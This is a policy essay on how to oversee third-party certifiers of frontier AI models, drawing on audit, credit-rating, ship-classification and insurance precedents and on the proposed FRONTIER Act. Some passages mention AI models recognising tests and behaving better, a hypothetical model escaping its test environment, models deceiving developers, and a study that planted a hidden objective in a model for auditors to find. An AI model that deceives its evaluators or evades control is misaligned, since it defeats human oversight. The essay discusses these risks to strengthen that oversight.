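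One explanation is that each auditor relies on the other. Deng, Lu and colleagues modelled this problem in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (2014) and showed that pairing one big firm with one small firm can produce less precise evidence than a single audit. In a hypothetical case, an extra week of testing costs $100,000 and reduces the expected damages from a missed fraud by $150,000, so a single auditor would do it. If two auditors split any damages equally, the week saves each of them only $75,000, so neither will pay for it alone.

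Each certifier may put in less effort if it expects the other to catch whatever it misses. This problem is worst when the two firms sign one opinion and share the blame for it. Separate verdicts reduce the problem, because a certifier that passes a bad system can't avoid blame if the other fails it, though they may not eliminate it.

H2A's account of the comparison cautiously favours joint audits. Joint audits can't by themselves solve the failure to detect major fraud, but they can help if the two auditors are good and really different. The formula has the same condition, since a low p and a low ρ both matter.

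### The British proposal

The 2018 collapse of Carillion, a large British construction and outsourcing company, led to several reviews of auditing. The *Statutory audit services market study* (2019) by the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, found that the Big Four accounting firms audited 97% of the 350 largest listed companies. It recommended that most of these companies hire two auditors, at least one from outside the Big Four. The most complex companies would be exempt at first, but the audit regulator could have another firm review their audits in progress.

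This proposal was mainly meant to strengthen competition. The CMA hoped that smaller firms would learn by working on large audits, which would give companies more auditors to choose from and so improve quality. It cited France as proof that joint audits could reduce the dominance of the largest firms without clear harm to quality. Critics replied that there was plenty of evidence that joint audits raised fees but little that they improved quality.

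BEIS's *Market Study on Statutory Audit Services* (2021), the business ministry's summary of a public consultation, reports that most respondents opposed the joint audit proposal. They worried that problems would fall between the two firms and that nobody had settled what would happen if the firms disagreed. The CMA had cited research suggesting that joint audits would cost 25% to 50% more, and several respondents expected a larger increase. Many also wanted changes to the liability rules, under which either firm could have to pay for the other's mistakes.

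Some respondents had money at stake, since companies would have paid the higher fees and the Big Four would have lost part of their work. But the smaller firms, which stood to gain, also doubted that they had enough staff yet. Respondents raised another problem that would be acute for AI. A firm that reviews a company's audit may have a conflict of interest when the company next looks for an auditor, so a rule meant to widen the choice of auditors could narrow it.

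Britain never adopted the proposal. According to AB magazine, a milder idea, "managed shared audit", in which a small firm would work alongside one of the Big Four, had long faded from discussion by early 2026. In January 2026 the minister responsible told a parliamentary committee that the government would not even consult on its wider package of audit reforms (McDougall, 2026). He said that some of the reforms would raise costs for business, that audits had improved since Carillion and that parliamentary time was short. The British case is therefore good evidence of how hard it is to get a second auditor into law, but it doesn't show whether one would have worked.

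### Two ratings for structured debt

The EU went further with credit ratings. Since 2013, an issuer that wants a rating for a structured product, such as a mortgage-backed security, has had to appoint at least two agencies, which must rate it independently of each other. The rule, reproduced by ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, bars the two from belonging to the same group, owning shares in each other or having board members in common, but the issuer still chooses and pays both.

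These conditions keep the agencies separate from each other, but the agencies still depend on the same issuer. Moody's and S&P also had separate owners, yet Griffin and his coauthors found evidence that the two agencies relaxed their standards to match each other before the 2008 crisis. In the formula, this kind of competition raises ρ.

The rule initially changed very little. ESMA's *Competition, choice and conflicts of interest in the credit rating industry* (2015) drew on 62 responses, more than half of them from issuers. Most of those who commented on the rule said it had changed little or nothing, because issuers already bought two ratings. The European Central Bank, for example, required two before it would accept such securities as collateral. Only one issuer reported buying an extra rating because of the rule, at a cost of about €70,000. None of the investors who responded wanted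 the law to require a set number of ratings, and some feared such a requirement would encourage people to rely too much on ratings.

ESMA also found that only six agencies rated structured products in the EU, which it concluded was too few to satisfy both the two-rating rule and the EU's separate rotation rule. A state with three or four AI certifiers would face the same conflict, since every lab would need two certifiers at a time and rotation would rule out others.

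The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2016) was more positive. More agencies, including some small ones, were rating structured products, and the Commission said the rule seemed beneficial. But more agencies don't necessarily mean more accurate ratings. The Commission added that a second rating could affect the market only if investors knew about it. They could then compare the two ratings, and a large gap would raise doubts about one agency or both.

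In *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*, Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025) examined the interest rates on 12,469 European tranches issued between 1998 and 2018 to gauge whether investors thought the conflicts of interest had gone away. They treated identical ratings from every agency as a possible sign that the agencies were catering to the issuer. After the reforms, investors no longer treated such agreement as a risk, but signs of ratings shopping persisted, particularly for tranches with fewer published ratings.

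Karimov and colleagues note that an issuer could publish two ratings and still withhold a worse third one. They also do not establish whether the reforms or the lessons of the crisis changed investors' minds. Interest rates reflect what investors believe, and investors had badly misjudged these products before 2008, so the study is weak evidence that the ratings became more accurate.

American data on about 154,600 slices of mortgage debt rated between 1985 and 2012 are somewhat encouraging. When several agencies rated the same slice, they appeared to put more effort into updating their ratings and were better at telling risky slices from safe ones. An agency may take more care when it knows that investors can compare its work with a rival's. But issuers decided which slices got several ratings, so these slices may have differed in other ways.

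### A third rating that could only help

Corporate bonds show what can go wrong with a tie-breaker. In the 2000s, the most common rule for classifying bonds used the lower rating if a bond had two and the middle rating if it had three. Moody's and S&P rated almost every large American corporate bond, and Fitch usually supplied the third rating if the issuer wanted one.

A third rating could help a bond's issuer but couldn't hurt it. If Moody's rated a bond junk and S&P rated it investment grade, the bond counted as junk. If Fitch then rated it investment grade, the middle of the three ratings was investment grade, and so the bond counted as investment grade. If Fitch rated it junk, the bond still counted as junk.

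Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2009), in *Tiebreaker*, studied these third ratings between 2000 and 2008 and found that about a quarter of them improved the rating that counted. They considered three reasons an issuer might buy one: to give investors more information, to shop for a better grade, or to reach investment grade, which many institutions' rules required. The evidence best fitted the last reason. Issuers were more likely to have a Fitch rating when it could break a tie between Moody's and S&P, but only at the line between junk and investment grade.

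When Fitch broke such a tie, the bonds it rated investment grade then yielded about 0.4 percentage points less than those it rated junk. On a new $100 million bond, that would save the issuer $400,000 a year. Away from the line between investment grade and junk, a new Fitch rating had no clear effect on yields. Fitch's ratings also added little to predictions of default based on Moody's and S&P's ratings, whereas those ratings added a good deal to predictions based on Fitch's.

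Bongaerts and colleagues also found some signs of shopping, since Fitch was especially generous where its rating could move a bond into investment grade. Issuers decided when to ask Fitch, so the study can't fully separate the effect of a rating from the effect of the kind of bond that got one. But the rule is flawed regardless of these estimates. When an extra opinion can only help the client, clients who need help will seek one, and the certifier that supplies it has a reason to be generous.

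### What two AI certifiers would have in common

Two AI certifiers could make highly correlated errors even if a law forbade them from having the same owners or directors, as EU law does for rating agencies. Both might use the same published set of hacking tasks. If the lab's model had seen the answers in training, or recognised the test and behaved better than usual, both certifiers would get misleading results. They might also use the same AI model to read the evidence. A second investigator of the Hugging Face incident who relied on the same OpenAI model as METR would probably have missed some of the same things.

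Evaluators also recruit from the same few labs and share some donors, so two teams may make the same assumptions about which risks are serious.

Access is probably the biggest problem. Suppose that in 20% of bad systems the decisive evidence is in records the lab shows to nobody, so every certifier passes the system. In the other 80%, each certifier has an independent 12.5% chance of wrongly passing it. A single certifier then passes 30% of bad systems, and two certifiers both pass about 21%, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.58. Adding more certifiers could never bring the rate below 20%, so a legal right to see the missing records would catch more bad systems than a third or fourth certifier.

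Pairing a private certifier with a government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, might lower ρ. A lab can't dismiss the institute or cut its budget, and the institute may be able to use classified information that a private firm can't see. But the institute would need its own right of access, because an institute that depends on the lab's cooperation will miss the same problems as the private certifier. The UK institute also helps to fund METR, so those two would be less independent of each other than they look. A government that sees its leading lab as a national asset may also want that lab to pass.

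### Scarce staff and more keys to the lab

Two full assessments need roughly twice as many experts as one. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI has six people working for four months, or two person-years. If a full assessment took the same effort, certifying five labs once a year would take ten person-years with one certifier each and 20 with two. Twenty person-years of work would have kept Apollo's whole staff, as of January 2026, busy for at least a year. If the extra work forced certifiers to rush or hire inexperienced people, each would miss more bad systems, and two careless assessments could be worse than one careful one. If their errors were unrelated, two certifiers that each miss 55% of bad systems would both miss about 30% of them, the same as a single certifier that misses 30%.

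Every outsider with deep access is also another person through whom someone could steal a model or a trade secret. If each certifier brings a 1% chance of a serious leak every year, two bring a chance of almost 2%. A stolen model could do great harm to the public as well as the lab.

Making both certifiers work on the lab's premises and machines would reduce the danger, but it would also give the lab control of the tools and records that both rely on, which would raise ρ again. A better compromise is to limit the second certifier's access to what it needs for a few crucial tests, let it bring its own test questions, and have a public body rule quickly on any access the lab refuses.

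### Whether it would work for frontier AI

A second certifier is worth requiring for a few high-stakes questions, such as whether a model gives novices substantial help with biological weapons or can evade its developer's control. It is not yet worth requiring for everything. The Illinois audit, for instance, mostly checks whether a lab followed its own framework. Experts are scarce, and a second team would add little if the first did that check competently.

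Even for the most serious risks, a second certifier will add much protection only under three conditions:

- **Separate appointment.** The lab may choose one certifier, but a public body should assign the other. If the lab chooses both, it can pick two that are lenient in the same way.
- **Separate methods.** The second certifier should write some of its own tests and record its verdict before it sees the first one's. It should also use a different AI model to analyse the evidence where security allows.
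- **Disclosure of every verdict sought.** The lab and its certifiers should report each assessment when it begins, including any that the lab later cancels. Otherwise a lab could end an assessment that was going badly and start again with someone else.

If the two certifiers disagree, the model shouldn't count as certified. Both should publish their reasons, leaving out dangerous details, and the regulator should decide what happens next. The regulator could order another test on the disputed point, but the lab shouldn't be able to buy a third opinion to override a failure.

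The extra assessments in the FRONTIER Act as introduced could provide this kind of second opinion if the bill required the Under Secretary to choose a different IVO to do them. California can't make a lab use even one IVO, but its agency could require IVOs, as a condition of their status, to report every assessment they begin. This would make it much harder for a lab to hide a failed first attempt, without using extra experts or giving more outsiders access to a model.

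## Inspecting certifiers and making them answer for errors

A second certifier can be as careless as the first, and a public board can appoint one that turns out to be lenient. Someone therefore needs to check certifiers' work after they are appointed and penalise them when it is bad. In the inequality V > d × L, checks raise d, the chance that a false pass is discovered, and penalties raise L, the certifier's loss if it is discovered.

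| Tool | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation review | An accreditor examines a certifier's staff, methods and conflict rules | A well-organised certifier can still reach bad verdicts |
| File inspection | An inspector reads the records behind a finished certificate | The records won't show problems the certifier never looked for |
| Back-check | Someone repeats part of the certifier's tests | The test itself may be flawed |
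| Published results | The inspector names certifiers that did poor work | Some clients prefer a lenient certifier |
| Fine | A regulator charges the certifier for bad work | The certifier can't pay more than it has |
| Loss of licence | The accreditor bars the certifier from the market | Officials hesitate if there are few replacements |
| Liability | Injured people sue the certifier | It comes after the harm, and victims usually have to prove fault |

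### Inspections of company auditors

American accounting firms used to review one another, and each firm chose and paid its own reviewer. After Enron collapsed, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) took over this job for the auditors of listed companies. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's finished audits and, without redoing them, read the working papers to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion.

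*The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 firms with fewer than 100 listed clients stopped auditing listed companies between 2001 and 2008. These firms had worse review and inspection results than those that stayed, and had more often avoided peer review or broken the board's rules. The auditors that replaced them were more likely than they had been to issue a going-concern warning, which says that a company may not survive the coming year. Inspections seem to have driven out weak auditors, though the Sarbanes-Oxley Act raised auditors' costs in other ways at the same time.

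*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) makes a cleaner comparison, using the auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. The board is supposed to inspect these auditors too, but some governments, including China's, refused to let its inspectors in. Auditors that the board could inspect issued more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation. The two groups showed no such gap before inspections began, so other differences between the countries are a less likely explanation.

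*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) examines how investors responded to inspections of auditors. The inspections began to affect companies at different times, depending on their auditor and when their financial year ended, so the study could compare companies already covered with those not yet covered. Once the inspections covered a company, its share price responded more strongly to unexpected profits. Investors apparently trusted the figures more, although they could have been wrong to.

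These studies are good evidence that inspection makes auditors stricter, but weaker evidence that it makes them more accurate, because nobody knows how many of the extra warnings were deserved. Inspection also hasn't ended careless work. The board found that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion in 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024, down from 46% the year before. Inspectors choose risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

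The board publishes the faults it finds in particular audits, but it keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm addresses them within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to improve their controls. An inspector of AI certifiers could similarly delay publishing its criticisms of weak procedures, but not a finding that a certifier wrongly passed a model already in use.

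### European inspections of ship certifiers

The European Commission must assess each classification society that EU countries authorise to issue statutory certificates at least every two years. Inspectors from the European Maritime Safety Agency visit the society's offices and may board ships it has surveyed, so they can compare a surveyor's report with the ship itself. The PCAOB's inspectors, by contrast, mostly see only the auditor's files.

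Under the EU regulation, a classification society's contracts with shipowners must make each certificate conditional on the owner letting the Commission's inspectors aboard. The society also can't use a confidentiality clause to keep information from them. AI certifiers need the same rules, because otherwise a lab could block an inspection of its certifier by citing the non-disclosure agreement between them. Illinois could require every audit contract to give state inspectors access to both the auditor's files and the lab.

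The Commission can fine a society up to 5% of its average yearly turnover from the work the regulation covers, and can withdraw its EU recognition. It is hard to measure how much the inspections have improved surveys, because nearly all the leading societies have EU recognition, which leaves few others to compare them with.

### What courts have decided

Courts have reached very different results on whether a certifier must pay people harmed by something it approved.

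| Dispute | Ruling | Result for the certifier |
|---|---|---|
| *Erika* oil spill | France's highest court, 2012 | RINA was liable, and its conduct was reckless |
| *Prestige* oil spill | US appeals court, 2012 | ABS was not liable, because Spain had no evidence of recklessness |
| PIP breast implants (*Schmitt*) | EU Court of Justice, 2017 | TÜV Rheinland had limited duties under EU law, and national law decided its liability |
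| PIP breast implants | Paris Court of Appeal, 2021 | TÜV Rheinland was negligent |

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The EU Court of Justice ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, the notified body must take all necessary steps to find out. The court left it to each country to decide when patients can claim damages, and Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim.

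In France, by contrast, the highest court struck down a judgment in TÜV Rheinland's favour in 2018, and the Paris court found the company negligent in 2021. Patients in the two countries therefore got different rulings on the same certifier and factory.

How hard it is to hold a certifier liable depends a lot on how bad its conduct has to be. Spain chose to argue that ABS had been reckless, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. Victims also have no contract with the certifier, so a court must first decide whether it owed them a duty of care. In 1995 Britain's highest court refused to let cargo owners sue a classification society whose surveyor had allowed a damaged ship to sail, partly because it worried that societies facing such claims might avoid the ships that most needed inspection. An AI certifier afraid of lawsuits might similarly turn down the labs with the most dangerous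 models.

Judges also notice how small certifiers' fees are compared with the losses. In a 1993 case over a sunken cruise ship, an American appeals court noted that ABS had charged $85,000 while the owner wanted $264 million. The court took this as strong evidence that the parties had never meant ABS to guarantee the ship's safety.

Damages can exceed what a certifier owns. In January 2017 a French court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €60 million to 20,000 women with PIP implants, or €3,000 each. At that rate, paying all 400,000 women with the implants would cost €1.2 billion. A large testing group might survive such a bill, but a small AI evaluator would go bankrupt before it had compensated the victims of a catastrophe.

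The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, avoids this problem by letting victims of a catastrophe sue licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) only for wilful misconduct. An IVO that had followed the act and the government's guidance could not be guilty of it. Victims also couldn't demand an IVO's internal documents until a court had ruled on the IVO's request to dismiss the case. They would therefore need good evidence of deliberate wrongdoing before they could see the documents most likely to contain that evidence.

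Some protection is reasonable, since few small organisations would certify frontier models if one honest mistake could ruin them. But this much protection leaves careless IVOs with little to fear from courts. Brundage and colleagues favour narrower "safe harbors" that apply only if an auditor follows established best practices and that leave no gap in liability. A legislature could, for example, let victims sue for gross negligence and cap damages at ten times the certifier's yearly fee. A certifier paid $10 million a year could then lose up to $100 million, and could insure at least part of that.

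### Losing a licence under the FRONTIER Act

With lawsuits mostly ruled out, the bill relies on the threat of an IVO losing its licence. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls this a "stark binary incentive". He also expects IVOs to protect their reputations, because no developer wants one known for being slow or incompetent. But a developer could still prefer a lenient one.

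The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified failed to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the fault in a report and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure happened because the developer did not carry out that remedy.

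Under this rule, mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so officials could find that a model had failed before it hurt anyone. Incident reports would give them some evidence. The bill requires developers to report, within 72 hours, critical safety incidents including stolen models, loss of control and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post from the policy group Canary, points out that these incidents count even if they cause no harm.

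Suppose a model escapes from its test environment a month after an IVO judged the lab's safeguards adequate. The escape suggests that the IVO made a mistake, but the IVO could reply that the model's benefits still outweighed its risks, and no measurement could settle the dispute. The Canary post also complains that the bill gives officials no power to investigate the incidents that labs report. For the largest labs, though, officials could order a new assessment after an incident and demand the records behind the old one.

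The rule would also take away the licence of a careful IVO that used the best available methods but missed a fault, just as it would for a captured one. If officials later found such a failure for 2% of an IVO's clients each year, an honest IVO with three clients would have about a 26% chance of losing its licence within five years. That could discourage qualified groups from applying. It could also discourage the Under Secretary from finding a failure, because closing one of only three IVOs might leave several labs without a certifier.

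An IVO might protect itself by over-reporting, listing every fault it can imagine so that it can later point to the right one. The bill limits this tactic in three ways. First, each fault needs an adequate remedy, so a vague warning isn't enough. Second, the developer must respond within 14 days, and the IVO then has seven days to sign an opinion on whether the response is adequate. An IVO that lists 200 faults and then approves a plan to fix 20 would have trouble blaming the developer for the rest. Third, the developer chooses its IVO and might not rehire one that reports too many trivial faults.

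Some over-reporting would remain, and serious faults could get lost among trivial ones. The Under Secretary could reduce this over-reporting by requiring IVOs to rank their findings by severity and by publishing how many of the findings ranked most serious later proved correct.

A wider range of penalties would be easier to use. A first mistake could lead to closer supervision or a ban on taking new clients, while repeated mistakes or dishonesty could lead to revocation. The bill lets the Under Secretary write rules on corrective action, but it would require revocation after a failure of this kind. Its fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the verification rules apply to developers, not to IVOs.

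The office in charge could also be weak. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the bill establishes the office in a single line of its definitions. The bill provides no money, and the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, who would have no fixed term. An official whom the Secretary can dismiss at any time may hesitate to close an IVO that a powerful lab likes.

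Whistleblowers could expose bad assessments early. The bill lets any member of the public confidentially report a safety incident, but a sloppy assessment doesn't count as one, and an IVO employee who reported a sloppy assessment would have no protection against being fired. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, slightly overstates the problem when it criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

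### Insurers with their own money at stake

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, proposes replacing the IVO model with mandatory liability insurance. Its *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that IVOs have a conflict of interest because labs choose and pay them, whereas an insurer stakes its own capital on its judgment of a lab's risks.

Suppose a lab must carry $5 billion of insurance for harm to outsiders. An insurer examines the lab, estimates a 1 in 500 chance each year of a full claim, and so expects to pay out $10 million a year. It charges $15 million a year. If the true chance is 1 in 50, payouts will average $100 million a year and the insurer will lose an average of $85 million. It therefore has a reason to look for problems, demand better safeguards or raise the price.

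This arrangement has an advantage over fines and lawsuits against certifiers, because nobody has to prove that the insurer's assessment was careless. The insurer pays when the lab is liable for harm, so leniency, overconfidence and honest error all cost it money.

Insurers can also reduce risks that their customers would ignore. A LawAI post gives the example of a homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant, which also protects the neighbours, but gets no reward for protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house, so it has more reason to pay for fire safety. Similarly, an insurer that covered several labs might fund research that helped them all.

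But insurers pay only what the labs owe. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?*, American law generally makes AI developers liable only if they skipped well-established precautions that victims can prove would have prevented the harm. Few precautions are well established in frontier AI, so an insurer might owe little even after a disaster. Mandatory insurance would work much better alongside a rule that labs must pay for catastrophic harm whether or not they were careless. In its 2025 comments on a draft report by the Joint California Policy Working Group, LawAI argued that liability has the further advantage of letting companies choose their own safeguards, since they often know the cheapest effective ones.

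Insurers may also set prices too low. In the example above, the insurer that underestimated the risk tenfold would have an 82% chance of going ten years without a claim. It would look more profitable than a cautious rival, and labs would prefer it because it charged less. By the time it had to pay a claim, the managers who set the price might have collected their bonuses and left.

Insurers also lack information. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether those customers have the safeguards they describe. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Insurers would therefore need inspectors, who would probably come from the same small pool as the certifiers.

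Some insurers would rather not cover AI at all. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, citing the Financial Times, reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. A law requiring cover that nobody sold would amount to a ban on frontier AI, and legislators would face pressure to lower the requirement.

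The hardest cases are the largest disasters. An insurer with a $5 billion cap pays the same for a $5 billion disaster as for a $500 billion one, so it has no financial reason to worry more about the larger. Without a cap, the larger disaster would bankrupt it. EU rules generally require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, and an AI catastrophe could be rarer than that.

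Several proposals try to find more money:

- **Catastrophe bonds.** AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that labs pay investors who put money aside in advance and lose it if a defined disaster happens. The money would be there when victims needed it, but investors would also have to price a risk nobody has measured.
- **Shared liability.** A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier companies partly liable for one another's catastrophic failures, which might lead them to insure each other and monitor their rivals. Rivals have the expertise to do this, but a lab would be reluctant to show them its secrets.
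- **Government insurance.** Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory federal program that would charge a fee for each training run, based on the computing power used. A government can survive larger losses, but this fee would charge a careful lab as much as a careless one of the same size.

Insurance would be most useful for serious but survivable harms, such as a cyberattack that costs $1 billion. It can't replace someone whose job is to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release at all.

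### An inspection board for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want their "auditor of auditors" to be a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public analysis of audit quality. If AI companies contribute, their payments should be compulsory, like the fees listed companies pay to support the PCAOB. Otherwise a lab could stop funding an analysis that embarrassed its auditor.

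The board's workload would be small. If five labs each received two IVO reports a year, it could inspect all ten, whereas the PCAOB can review only a sample of audits. But the board would need the same scarce experts as the certifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five frontier labs, the government could do the assessments faster and more independently itself. That would remove the client-pays problem, but someone would still have to check the government's assessments.

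Certifiers can also capture the inspectors. KPMG, one of the Big Four accounting firms, hired PCAOB staff who brought or leaked confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG then improved the files before the inspectors arrived, and in 2019 it agreed to pay the SEC a $50 million penalty. An AI board should therefore choose its inspections at random, give short notice of them, and make its inspectors wait at least a year before joining a certifier or lab.

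Another public body has to supervise the board. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget, and the Government Accountability Office could review an AI board's work each year. The board would also need protection from politicians. The Canary post contrasts the National Transportation Safety Board, which was established by law and has lasted for decades, with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was based on an executive order. The government dissolved the cyber board in January 2025 in the middle of an investigation. A law would protect the board better, but not completely. The House of Representatives voted in 2025 to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate didn't agree.

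### Repeating a model evaluation

In Gujarat, back-checkers could measure the same smokestack with the same equipment, but repeating an AI evaluation takes more preparation. The board would need the exact version of the model the certifier tested, so the lab would have to keep a copy of that version after replacing it. The board would also need the test questions, the instructions and tools given to the model, the number of attempts allowed, the grading method and a record of which safeguards were on.

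Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. The FRONTIER Act would require labs and IVOs to keep each report and its supporting materials for five years, but it doesn't expressly require labs to keep the model itself.

Chance also complicates comparisons, because a model can pass a test once and fail it the next time. If a model succeeds with probability p, the typical error in a success rate measured over n attempts is

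√[p(1 − p)/n]

Suppose a certifier reports that a model completed a hacking task in 20 of 100 attempts, and the back-checker gets 30 of 100. The gap is 10 percentage points, but the typical error in the gap is about 6 points, so chance could explain it. If each had made 400 attempts and found the same rates, the typical error would be about 3 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. Tests with more attempts cost more, and the lab shouldn't be able to limit the computing power available for them.

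The board could repeat a random 20% of a certifier's tests, as in Gujarat. It would then have a 20% chance of repeating any one test that the certifier misreported, and a 49% chance of repeating at least one if the certifier misreported three.

Repeating a certifier's test exactly can show that it reported its results honestly, but will also reproduce any flaw in the test. The board should therefore add some questions that neither the lab nor the certifier has seen, in case the model had learned the answers or recognised the test.

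The board could also plant a fault in a model to see whether certifiers find it. Anthropic researchers tried something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could use the model but not see its inner workings or training data, failed. With a planted fault, the board knows the right answer, which it rarely does with real models, and it can test certifiers without waiting for a disaster. But a certifier that finds planted faults may still miss subtler problems or be lenient with a paying client, so these tests measure competence better than honesty.

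### Whether it would work for frontier AI

Inspection is worth starting as soon as the first compulsory audits begin. It works even if the lab chooses its certifier, and the evidence from accounting is better for inspection than for rotating auditors or adding a second one. Illinois should give a state body the right to read auditors' complete files, enter the labs and repeat a sample of tests. California could add routine inspections to AB 1405, which now depends mainly on complaints. Officials in both states would need the power to impose moderate penalties, because they will rarely want to close one of the few certifiers available.

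Liability is a weaker tool here. Courts may take a decade to rule, and the victims of a catastrophe could never recover most of their losses from a certifier. Certifiers should still be liable for gross negligence, up to an amount they can insure. If labs were also required to carry insurance, insurers would provide a useful second judgment of their risks, but the public would still bear most of the cost of the worst disasters.
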